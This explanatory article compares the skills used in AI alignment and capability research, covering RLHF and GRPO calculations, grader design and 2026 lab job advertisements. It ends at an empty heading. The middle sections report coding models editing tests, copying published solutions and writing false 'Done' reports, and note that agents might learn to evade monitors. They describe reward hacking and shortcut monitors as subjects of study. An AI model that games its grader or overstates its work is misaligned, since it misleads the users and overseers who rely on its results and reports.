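# Shared Skills in Alignment and Capability Research, and How They Move Researchers Between the Two

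## What is the difference between alignment and capability research inside an AI company?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ technical researchers for two broad purposes. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, honestly and without causing harm. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Alignment researchers are part of the safety staff, which is everyone a company employs to reduce risks from AI, including people who test models for dangerous abilities and people who work on policy. Alignment and capability research require many of the same technical skills, and researchers move between them in both directions. How far the shared skills explain those moves matters to anyone who trains, funds or recruits safety researchers, because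 a person hired for one purpose may end up serving the other.

### Sorting research by its aim

Alignment concerns what a system tries to do, and capability concerns what it can do. It is often easy to tell which of the two an advance serves. A contributor to the online forum thread *Alignment and capabilities* lists advances that serve only capability: faster chips, better optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model during training) and the transformer (the network design behind most current models). The thread's opening post gives a harder case, a chess system whose programmer intends it to win. A version that wins more often is more capable and also, in one sense, closer to what the programmer intended.

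In *Defining alignment research*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) rejects sorting research by its effects, because people can rarely foresee them and alignment researchers disagree about which ones are good. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries things and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher score. In RLHF, that score comes from a model of people's preferences. Ngo writes that RLHF makes language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently.

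Ngo also objects to defining alignment research by the researcher's aim. When a commenter on *Defining alignment research* proposed that definition, Ngo replied that it would count someone as an alignment researcher for training a frontier model so that others could study its alignment. He suspected that part of Anthropic's scaling team thinks this way. He prefers to judge the research itself, by whether it looks for rare worst-case failures and whether it explains how models work inside. The commenter answered that people usually state their motives, and that researchers can judge their own motives more easily than the long-term impact of their work.

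When tracking researchers' moves within a company, it is most practical to classify their work by the project's aim rather than their private motives. A team's charter or a paper's introduction normally states that aim, while motives may be mixed and the long-run effect unknown. By this standard, Ngo's hypothetical member of the scaling team does capability research, whatever their reason for doing it.

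Some projects are still hard to classify as either alignment or capability research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) puts them in a category called "alignment capabilities", which covers new training methods, including RLHF, that make systems more helpful, honest and harmless. This category is separate from capabilities research and from "alignment science", which checks whether systems really are aligned. Anthropic acknowledged a recurring debate over whether RLHF, which also generates economic value, was "really" safety research. The company concluded that it was, because its later alignment methods depended on RLHF.

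### One behaviour, two aims

Teaching a model to follow instructions shows why a project's aim does not determine which skills it needs. After pretraining, the first and largest training stage, a language model has learned to predict what comes next on a web page, which is different from doing what a user asks.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google Research treated the gap as a problem of performance in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They wanted a model to do well on kinds of task that were not included in its fine-tuning, the further training given after pretraining. They took a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), rewrote 62 datasets as written instructions, using ten templates for each, and fine-tuned the model on the mixture. For each test they held back a whole family of tasks, so a model tested on translation,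 for example, had not been fine-tuned on any translation data. The resulting model, FLAN, beat OpenAI's larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model received worked examples in the prompt.

OpenAI's Alignment team started from a different problem. Bigger models still made up facts, produced toxic text and failed to do what users wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a three-step remedy.

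1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt. From these rankings the team trained a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer.
3. The team used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred answers from the smallest resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The new models, called InstructGPT, also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% vs. 41%) on tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text.

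Google's researchers wanted higher scores on unfamiliar tasks, and OpenAI's wanted a model that did what its users meant. Their daily work must have been similar, since both groups started with a pretrained model, assembled instruction data, trained the model on it and tested the result on material held back from training. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on the FLAN data and compared it with their own models on prompts from OpenAI's customers. It did slightly worse than their model that had only been through the imitation step.

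The match is not perfect. Wei and colleagues used neither human rankings nor reinforcement learning, so an engineer from their project would have had to learn new methods at OpenAI. But that difference came from the method rather than the aim, and the reinforcement learning calculation is the same whatever the score measures.

### Where the teams work as a model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of AI development and notes that they often overlap. Pretraining, one of these stages, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Capability researchers work on the design of the network, the choice of data and the efficiency of the run. Safety staff have a smaller and less obvious role. They can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data and test a partly trained model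 for early signs of bad behaviour. OpenAI has a team for this, and its job advertisement, *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, combines both aims in the goal of "safer, more capable base models".

Post-training turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. It needs less computing power than pretraining, but a great deal of human labour. Capability researchers use reinforcement learning at this stage to train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, while alignment researchers use it to train models to be honest and to act on what the user meant. Another job advertisement, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, describes a team that works mainly with reinforcement learning and collaborates with the post-training and product-facing teams. The team studies failures such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score from its grader (the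 program, model or person that scores each attempt) in a way the grader's designer did not intend. The post advertised in Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* similarly sits in a safety group that works closely with the organisation responsible for post-training the company's Gemini models.

Post-training has also become more important to capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs. Alignment researchers already did much of their work in post-training, so this shift has brought capability researchers towards the same part of the process.

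Developers typically alternate between post-training and evaluation, the testing of what a model can do or how it behaves, until the model meets its specification. Capability teams need evaluations to see whether a change has helped, and safety staff need them to find out whether a model has become dangerous, which often means measuring capability too. The Preparedness team described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* monitors and predicts what frontier systems can do. Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment team reports in a hiring notice, *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind is hiring*, that it developed a method of measuring AI progress over years, which now underlies a public index of model capabilities. The team built the method to support governance, but a capability researcher could use the same index to see which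 models are ahead.

To prepare a model for release, developers give it web access and tools, and add filters that block harmful requests. Capability engineers build the software that lets the model plan and act, while safety staff build the filters, watch for misuse and check that the product complies with the law. In May, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that matches its safety practices to legal requirements in California and the European Union.

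A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that AI agents, which carry out many steps in real settings with little supervision, blur the boundaries between development, testing and deployment. In August 2026, after a security incident and early evidence that a coming model might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI tightened its controls on training. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and monitors those runs whenever they involve tools. This alignment work happens during the same runs that make the models more capable.

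### Safety work that overlaps less

The alignment research described so far is empirical, meaning that researchers train models and test them. This emphasis is natural inside a large company. Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need access to frontier models, because many serious problems might appear only in near-human-level systems and some safety methods work only on large models. Companies that hold this view create jobs for people who can work with large models.

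Theoretical alignment research uses concepts and mathematics to study how future systems might behave and what could keep them safe. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a guide from a careers nonprofit, points people with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science towards it, and tells strong software engineers that they could apply for empirical posts straight away. Theoretical and empirical work overlap. Google DeepMind's safety team says that conceptual arguments about future AI drive much of its work, but it expects its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers. Theoretical work can also be relevant to capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for mathematical work on how agents reason, kept some of its research secret because, as Ngo recounts, it thought the work could advance AI.

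Interpretability researchers run experiments and write a lot of code to explain what happens inside a trained model, whereas a post-training team tries to change how the model behaves. Interpretability findings can also be useful for capability research. Ngo mentions activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs and can bring out more capable behaviour.

Policy work is furthest from model training, although some of it is technical. The team described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* builds methods for gathering public input into a model's values and studies what happens when people treat AI as human. A pretraining team has little use for a policy specialist's legal knowledge, but every day it needs the skills of an empirical alignment researcher who can debug a large training run.

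Companies group the work in their own ways, so job titles are a poor guide to these differences. Anthropic lists separate research teams for alignment, interpretability, societal impacts and stress-testing models (the Frontier Red Team). An earlier Google DeepMind notice, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, put both interpretability and the supervision of advanced models under alignment.

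### Four routes between safety and capability

A reassignment is a change in a researcher's work between safety and capability, in either direction. It can happen by four routes.

- **Transfer by management.** The company assigns a researcher to a team with the other aim. The employer stays the same and the project changes.
- **Merger of a team.** The company folds one team into another. Researchers may keep their colleagues and even their projects for a while, but they now answer to a manager with different priorities.
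- **Capability use of a safety project.** The company finds that a method built for safety also makes models more useful, and its authors stay on to develop it for that purpose. Nobody changes desks, and an organisation chart would show nothing.
- **A new employer.** The researcher leaves for a job elsewhere. This is a reassignment only if the aim of the work changes too. Someone who leaves an alignment team at one company for an alignment team at another has changed employer without changing sides.

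Researchers have the most say over a move when they change employers, and may have very little when the move results from a merger. These kinds of move therefore need different explanations, even when the researchers have identical skills.

### Did the skills cause the move?

Shared skills can cause a researcher's move, merely permit it, or play no part in it. They cause the move when a manager who cannot find enough people to run reinforcement learning experiments takes two from the alignment team because they know how. They only permit it when an alignment researcher who could not do a capability job without them takes that job because it pays twice as much, or because of a change of mind about the risks. They play no part when the new work does not use them, as when an engineer gives up training models to write policy.

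A researcher's skills can cause a move or only make it possible, and the two are easy to confuse because in both cases the move would fall through without the skills. A better test is whether the researcher would have moved with the same skills but without the other reason, such as a higher salary or a reorganisation. If so, because some team wanted those skills badly enough, the skills look like the cause. If not, they were a condition of the move, and something else prompted it. A single move can have both kinds of reason, since a company may offer a high salary precisely because the skills are scarce.

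Outsiders seldom see enough of a company's decisions to apply this test to a particular person, but they can compare groups. If empirical alignment researchers moved into capability work far more often than theorists or policy specialists, that would be good evidence that skills matter. However, it would not show whether managers had sought those skills or the researchers had simply been free to accept a better offer.

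## Which skills do the two kinds of research share, and which do they not?

An empirical alignment researcher and a capability researcher who works on post-training could do much of each other's daily work. Most of the overlap is in reinforcement learning, making post-training data and graders, running large-scale experiments, and designing evaluations. Other skills carry over less well. The ratings in the last column of this table are rough.

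| Skill | Use in capability research | Use in alignment research | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Train a model to solve more tasks | Train a model to be honest and follow the user's intent | Large |
| Data and graders | Score whether the work is right | Score how the model did the work and what it told the user | Large, apart from deciding what deserves a high score |
| Large-scale experimentation | Find changes that keep raising scores as computing power grows | Find out whether good behaviour lasts as computing power grows | Large |
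| Evaluation design | Measure whether a new version is better | Measure what a model could do in the wrong hands, and whether it misbehaves | Large, apart from deciding what to measure |
| Interpretability | Find faults and steer a model | Explain what a model is computing | Partial |
| Judging untested conditions | Predict performance on new tasks | Predict behaviour where nobody can run a safe test | Partial |
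| Threat modelling | Rarely needed | Work out who could cause harm, and how | Small |
| Alignment theory | Rarely needed | Reason about systems that do not exist yet | Small |

### Reinforcement learning from preferences

A reinforcement learning project follows the same cycle whatever its aim. The researcher collects prompts, has the model answer them, scores the answers and updates the model. The researcher then reads samples, looks for faults in the scoring and starts again.

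Some qualities, such as a clear explanation, are easy to recognise but hard to define. For these the scores come from a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, derives the standard way to train one. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a "loss", a number that measures how badly it predicted which of two answers a person chose:

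loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r(preferred) is the reward model's score for the answer the person chose, and r(rejected) is its score for the other one. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference between the two scores into the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would choose the preferred answer. The loss is the negative natural logarithm (log) of that probability, so it is small when the probability is high and large when it is low.

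If the two answers score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score would not change it.

The researcher then uses the reward model to train the language model, with this objective:

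maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- x is a prompt, y is an answer to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer.
- E is the expected value: the average over the prompts and over the answers that the model gives.
- π is the model in training, and π_ref is the starting model, which the researcher keeps unchanged for comparison. Each assigns a probability to every possible answer.
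- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x.
- β is a number chosen by the researcher that sets the cost of moving away from the starting model.

If an answer has become twice as likely as it was at the start, it adds log 2, or 0.69, to the divergence. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.07 points of reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, and a language model that moves too far from its starting point can produce answers that score well without being good.

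Neither formula specifies what makes an answer preferable. A capability team might ask people which of two explanations is more useful, and an alignment team might ask which is more candid about uncertainty. According to Lambert, researchers proposed the modern form of reward models as a tool for studying value alignment, the problem of making systems act on human values.

Researchers often don't need a reward model for problems with checkable answers. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as applying the same algorithms with a different source of reward.

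### Eight attempts at a coding task

One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. It compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same task.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task. The grader runs a set of tests on each attempt and gives it 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Two attempts score 1 and six score 0, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The successes are 0.75 above the mean and the failures 0.25 below it. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

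√[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8] = √0.1875 = 0.433

Each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Every word in an attempt receives the same advantage, so training also discourages any sensible steps in a failed attempt. To stop one batch from changing the model too much, the algorithm ignores further gains once a word's probability has moved past a set limit.

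An experienced practitioner knows where this calculation can go wrong. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +2.65. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. One variant drops the division, but this puts less weight on rare successes at hard tasks, which may be what the model most needs to learn from.

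Researchers compute the standard deviation in different ways. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, divides by the number of attempts, as in the example. Dividing by one fewer, which is also common, would give advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, notes that the choice of divisor and the number of attempts both affect the estimate.

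### Changing the grader

Now suppose the model ended each of the eight attempts with a written report to the user. The researcher replaces the grader with one that gives 1 if the report is accurate about which tests failed, if any, and 0 if it conceals a failure. Both successful attempts had accurate reports. In two of the six failed attempts, the model listed the failed tests, and in the other four it reported that the work was complete. Four attempts now score 1, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

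| Attempts | Tests | Report | Advantage when the grader rewards passing tests | Advantage when the grader rewards honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All passed | Accurate | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| 2 | Some failed | Lists the failed tests | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| 4 | Some failed | Describes the work as complete | −0.58 | −1.00 |

Most of the engineering is the same. The researcher still needs a separate copy of the code for each attempt, a program that runs the tests, a way to produce eight attempts at once, and the same calculation and update. The test results, which used to be the score, are now used to check the report. A capability engineer could make this change with little new code if someone had already decided what counts as an honest report.

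That decision is difficult. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that AI agents wrote about real programming work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The reports came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate may differ elsewhere. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real progress. One agent passed 225 tests but sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". A grader that compared the report only with the test results would have missed the error.

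The researcher also has to decide how much evidence a claim needs. In one of the reports, an agent stated that an installation command had created a file. The command had succeeded, and it normally creates that file, so the human annotators accepted the claim. An automated detector built by Yang and colleagues rejected it because the agent had not checked that the file existed. Both standards are defensible, and training would push a model towards whichever the researcher chose.

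A grader that only penalises false claims can also make reports worse, because a model can score well by claiming almost nothing. Yang and colleagues propose testing the grader on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is faithful and one that hedges too much. The grader should give all three the same score for the task but different scores for reporting.

Researchers then have to weigh the two scores against each other. In the table, the new grader gives an honestly reported failure +1.00, the same as a working solution. A model trained only on that score would get no extra reward for finishing the task.

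Finally, the researcher must judge whether the grader is accurate enough to train on. The detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. That is good enough to help a human reviewer, but Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it.

People outside alignment research can make these judgements too. Yang and colleagues, at Peking University and Microsoft, treat false reports as a software engineering problem because developers rely on the reports when deciding what to accept. An alignment researcher also worries about whether a model that learned honesty in these conditions would stay honest when lying would benefit it and nobody was checking.

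### Making the data and the graders

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team builds coding tasks from corrections that programmers have already made to public software projects. The team separates each correction from the tests that came with it, restores the project to its earlier, broken state, and adds a script that runs the tests. The script must fail on the broken version and pass on the corrected one.

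Even so, many tasks are faulty. Some have instructions of only a few words, and some have tests that check for something not in the instructions. The team therefore uses an AI judge to check that each task has clear instructions and tests that match them. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a zero success rate did not always mean a task was hard. When the team trained a model only on tasks that passed inspection, its results improved on two of three coding benchmarks and stayed about the same on the third.

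An alignment researcher would build data for the honest-report grader in much the same way, but would choose different tasks. An impossible task is a defect in data meant to teach coding, but it can be valuable for teaching honesty because the only good outcome is for the model to report that it could not do the task.

Tests are less useful for judging web pages, which also have to look right. The Qwen Team had AI graders score models' work on 671 web-design tasks against checklists that averaged 26 items. The graders ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, but they agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons. Such graders may be adequate for choosing between models but poor for reinforcement learning, which depends on scores for individual answers.

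The team also used reactions to a coding assistant from its company's software engineers. Only 3.5% of the engineers' follow-up messages were positive, while 20% were negative and the rest neutral. The AI judge recorded whether the user approved and, separately, whether the reaction was fair. Training a model to be honest requires the same distinction, since people may dislike an accurate report that their program still does not work.

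### Reward hacking harms both kinds of work

A grader for coding tasks usually checks only the finished program, so a model can sometimes pass by cheating. When the Qwen Team reviewed its models' attempts at coding tasks, it found them editing the tests and searching the internet for the original fix. In about 4% of attempts, the model retrieved material from the published solution. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so the training was rewarding models for looking up the solution.

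The team added a monitor that checks the full record of each attempt, including commands, web access and edited files, and lowers the reward when it finds a known shortcut. An AI reviewer regularly examines new attempts and adds any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed using a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

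The two shares add up to the ordinary pass rate, which fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. Anyone who looked only at that rate would have concluded that the monitor had made the model worse.

Capability teams and alignment researchers would read the same logs and make many of the same repairs to fix reward hacking, but for different reasons. A capability team wants it fixed because the score no longer measures skill. A model that scored well by copying published corrections would have none to copy for a customer's new bug. An alignment researcher wants it fixed because the model has learned to pursue the score instead of what the user asked for, and a more capable model with access to more tools could do that in more damaging ways.

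Capability and alignment researchers might disagree about when the repair was finished. The monitor that penalised shortcuts during training also counted them afterwards, so any shortcut it missed would look like a success. A capability team could be satisfied with good results on new tasks that have no solution online. An alignment researcher would also want to know whether the model had stopped cheating or had learned to cheat in ways the monitor could not detect.

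Better graders do not remove the problem entirely. Lambert's slides describe directly checkable rewards as exact and a reward model's scores as approximate. The Qwen Team argues that every grader, including a set of tests, is only a stand-in for what the user wants. Its evidence supports that view for coding tasks, where programs that relied on copied solutions passed the tests. Lambert's description is a better fit for mathematics problems with a single correct answer.

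### Running large experiments

Lambert's slides include an example of the scale involved. The main reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1, an openly published model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, the specialised chips used for training. That is roughly 150,000 GPU-hours, and the model was still improving when the developers had to stop.

Researchers can't test every idea at that size, so they try each one on a small model first, changing one thing at a time and comparing the result with an unchanged baseline. They repeat the trial to see whether the difference was luck, and only then commit to a long run. During the run they look for faults, many of which are unrelated to the aim of the research. For example, the computers that generate attempts may use a slightly older version of the model than the computers that update it, and the engineers have to correct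 for the mismatch.

Capability researchers use these runs to find out which changes keep raising scores as they add computing power. Alignment researchers want to know whether a good behaviour persists as computing power increases. OpenAI's alignment science team also studies what happens as tasks get longer and people try harder to break the safeguards.

Experience with long training runs is valuable to both kinds of research, partly because some problems appear only late in a run. In the Qwen Team's unmonitored training, the pass rate stayed high while the model's genuine performance dropped sharply towards the end. Researchers could detect this decline only by running the training long enough and separating honest successes from shortcuts.

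### Measuring what a model can do

A good evaluation starts with deciding what the result is for. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, lists the steps for outside evaluators in order: settling their objectives, choosing suitable evaluations, designing the test procedure, and running experiments in capability elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability.

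Elicitation matters because a model's first score may be far below its best. Evaluators can improve the prompt, give the model tools, let it make several attempts, or train it further on similar tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would have.

METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published example guidelines for doing this without inflating the result. Evaluators refine their methods on one set of tasks and measure the model on another. The final score is meant to represent what the model could do after plausible further improvement, because someone who wanted to misuse the model might fine-tune it or change its prompts.

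A product team uses the same techniques to get better results for customers, and it also needs separate test tasks to check whether the improvement is real. The team can stop when a further gain isn't worth pursuing, but a risk evaluator has to continue until the model has had about as much help as a capable attacker could give it. Stopping earlier could make a dangerous model look safe.

The two kinds of research may also need different numbers from the same data. Suppose a model succeeds on 25% of its attempts. A product team would care most about that rate, because it would frustrate most customers. A risk evaluator would care most about the chance that someone who can make eight attempts and recognise a success gets at least one, which is 90% if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.75⁸ = 0.90).

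Once an evaluator has found a better prompt or set of tools, a product team can use it too. A researcher who is good at eliciting dangerous abilities is therefore likely to be good at improving a product.

### What transfers poorly

The skills that transfer poorly matter more for some moves than others. An alignment researcher who joins a capability team in post-training can do without threat modelling and alignment theory, but a capability engineer who joins a safety team has to learn some of these skills or depend on colleagues who have them. Capability research also has its own specialisms, especially in pretraining, where a researcher who has only worked on honesty training would have much to learn.

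**Threat modelling** means working out who might use a model to cause harm, what resources they would have, and which part of the plan the model would help with. It determines how hard an evaluator should push during elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' written safety policies, gave a score of 75% to one policy's commitment to match elicitation to the resources of likely attackers, including by fine-tuning the model. The paper suggested giving more detail about the attackers' assumed resources and the computing power used for fine-tuning. An engineer can run fine-tuning on any budget, but choosing a realistic budget takes knowledge of attackers. A specialist in cybersecurity or biology may have more of that knowledge than someone who trains models.

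Alignment theory calls for a different kind of reasoning from experimental work, although capability researchers do use its results. The Qwen Team cites theoretical work in arguing that training hard on an imperfect score inevitably leads to reward hacking. It also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way. The theorem does not rule out checking particular programs well, so it gives only limited support to the team's claim that perfect grading is unrealistic. Noticing a limit like that takes some theoretical training, but a person can build excellent graders without it.

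Interpretability research shares only some of its skills with capability research. An engineer who can run a large model, record its internal signals and train small networks on them already has many of the practical skills. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a blog post about work that serves both aims, includes interpretability and mentions finding faults in models as one use. It also warns that most methods of explaining a model are not very faithful to what the model does. A coder can run tests to check quickly, if imperfectly, whether a program works. An interpretability researcher who thinks a signal represents deception has to design an experiment, perhaps changing the signal and predicting how the model's answers will change, and then consider whether another explanation would fit equally well. Building reward models gives little practice in this kind of experimental reasoning.

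**Judging whether a behaviour will hold in untested conditions** is partly a standard problem in machine learning. In his slides, Lambert calls generalisation to new tasks the main challenge in training with checkable rewards. Capability researchers routinely test for it by keeping whole kinds of task out of training, as the FLAN team did. This usually works for a coding model, because the researcher can find more coding tasks and a failed test does little harm.

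Honesty is harder to test in this way. A researcher who had used the honest-report grader could remove the test log, penalize the model for admitting failure, or lead it to believe that nobody would check, and then measure how its honesty varied. But the researcher would still have to judge what the model would do if it had access to a company's live systems and made a mistake that no log recorded. Staging that situation for real could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

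## What do AI companies ask for when they hire safety researchers?

When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind advertised for safety researchers in 2026, they mostly wanted people who could write good software and train or test large models. Their capability teams wanted much the same skills. The safety advertisements included few of the skills that transfer poorly between safety and capability work, such as threat modelling.

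### OpenAI's safety posts

In June, OpenAI's Alignment Science team was looking for someone with strong hands-on experience of training, evaluating or debugging large models, and excellent Python skills. Applicants also needed experience in reinforcement learning, post-training, model evaluation or related experimental research, so someone who had only built evaluations could qualify. The post paid $250K–$445K plus equity. OpenAI also advertised for a *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, to join a team that monitors what AI agents do and steps in when they go wrong. That job had almost the same technical requirements and the same pay.

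By September OpenAI was also advertising a safety job, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, that required no prior safety or alignment experience. It welcomed people who had only recently decided that safety was important. The job was to train frontier models to avoid harmful actions, and to turn real incidents into tests and training data. OpenAI wanted applicants who were strong in research engineering, machine learning engineering, quantitative research or applied work on models. The pay was $380K–$500K.

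Other safety posts at the company are harder to get. The requirements for OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* include a PhD or equivalent research experience, skill in designing large-scale machine learning systems, and a deep understanding of the science behind alignment techniques. An engineer from a capability team could easily have the first two. The third might take some study, although anyone who has worked on RLHF already knows one of the main techniques.

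### Three pairs of advertisements

To compare the two kinds of post directly, the table below pairs one safety advertisement with one capability advertisement from each company.

- **OpenAI:** the Alignment Science post, and OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, for the team that built the o1 and o3 reasoning models.
- **Anthropic:** Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)*, for the teams that improve its Claude models at coding and using computers.
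- **Google DeepMind:** Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026), and Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Gemini Code Post-training* (2026).

"Core" means the company listed the item among its main requirements, even if only as one of several alternatives. "Plus" means it was optional, and "no" means the company did not ask for it. OpenAI lists no optional qualifications, so everything it asks of applicants counts as core. The scores exclude descriptions of the job's duties and the standard paragraphs about the company. "Large-scale training" includes experience with the computer clusters it runs on, and "concern about risk" includes any request that applicants care about safety or the effects of AI.

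| | OpenAI, safety | OpenAI, capability | Anthropic, safety | Anthropic, capability | Google DeepMind, safety | Google DeepMind, capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Core | Core | Plus | Plus | Plus | Core |
| Large-scale training | Core | No | Plus | Plus | Plus | Plus |
| Evaluation | Core | No | No | No | No | Core |
| Software engineering | Core | Core | Core | Core | Core | Core |
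| Publications | No | No | Plus | No | No | No |
| Threat modelling | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Concern about risk | Core | No | Core | Core | No | No |

Software engineering is the only skill that all six advertisements list as a core requirement. All six also list reinforcement learning, either as a core requirement or as a plus. The Anthropic pair matches most closely, with the same score on six of the seven lines, while the Google DeepMind pair agrees on five and the OpenAI pair on four. These counts slightly overstate the match because they include lines on which neither team asked for anything. Without those lines, the pairs agree on four of five at Anthropic, two of four at Google DeepMind and two of five at OpenAI.

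The mismatches don't follow a pattern. OpenAI asked more of its alignment applicants than of its RL applicants, while Google DeepMind asked more of its coding applicants than of its safety applicants. Some of the gaps probably come from differences in the length of the advertisements. OpenAI's RL team almost certainly needs evaluations, for example, but its short list of requirements doesn't mention them.

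Concern about risk does not distinguish the two kinds of job either. Anthropic wants its RL engineers to be committed to developing safe and beneficial systems, and it gives a lot of weight to their answer when its application form asks why they want to work there. Google DeepMind did not ask for this commitment in either advertisement, although it describes the safety team's purpose as reducing catastrophic risk.

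The safety and capability advertisements differ more clearly in whether they mention experience of safety research, which the seven lines do not cover. Anthropic asks alignment applicants to have some familiarity with the field, and Google DeepMind prefers people who have already contributed to it. None of the three capability advertisements mentions such experience. The requirement is modest, and OpenAI removed it for the Agent Safety post.

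### How far to trust the comparison

Choosing different posts would have changed some of the scores. Publications barely feature in the table, but Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026) requires at least one publication in machine learning, and its *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires contributions to peer-reviewed papers. Both posts are for research scientists, whereas the Google DeepMind posts in the table are for research engineers. Whether an applicant needs papers may therefore depend more on the type of post than on whether the team works on safety.

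The row for threat modelling has a similar weakness, because all three safety posts in the table are for people who train and study models. In September OpenAI was also advertising a research post on frontier cybersecurity risks, and whoever fills it will presumably need to know how attackers work.

Six advertisements are also a very small sample. OpenAI alone had 785 open jobs in September. At least 12 were research jobs in its Alignment and Safety Systems teams, and at least 16 were in the two groups that handle post-training for its agents and its general models. The Alignment Science job from June was no longer listed.

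A job advertisement describes the people a company hopes will apply, but it doesn't show whom the company hires or why. Managers may reject applicants for reasons they never publish. An interviewer on a safety team could care a great deal about how a candidate reasons about risk, even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. Companies also relax the requirements they do publish. Anthropic, for example, tells alignment applicants that they need not have every skill the job involves. Records of which applicants received offers and which were rejected would be much better evidence, but companies rarely release them.

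Still, the resemblance extends to posts outside the table. OpenAI's *Agent Post-Training, Context Research*, a capability post, is for someone who can take a vague problem with a model's behaviour, form a hypothesis, run the experiment, analyse the result and decide what to do next. OpenAI's general alignment post has nearly the same description, except that the last step is deciding what the evidence supports. The post-training team also wants people with opinions about what makes an agent honest, and its duties include some work on alignment. At Google DeepMind, experience with reward models is an advantage for both the senior safety scientist and the engineer who trains Gemini to code.

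### Advertised pay

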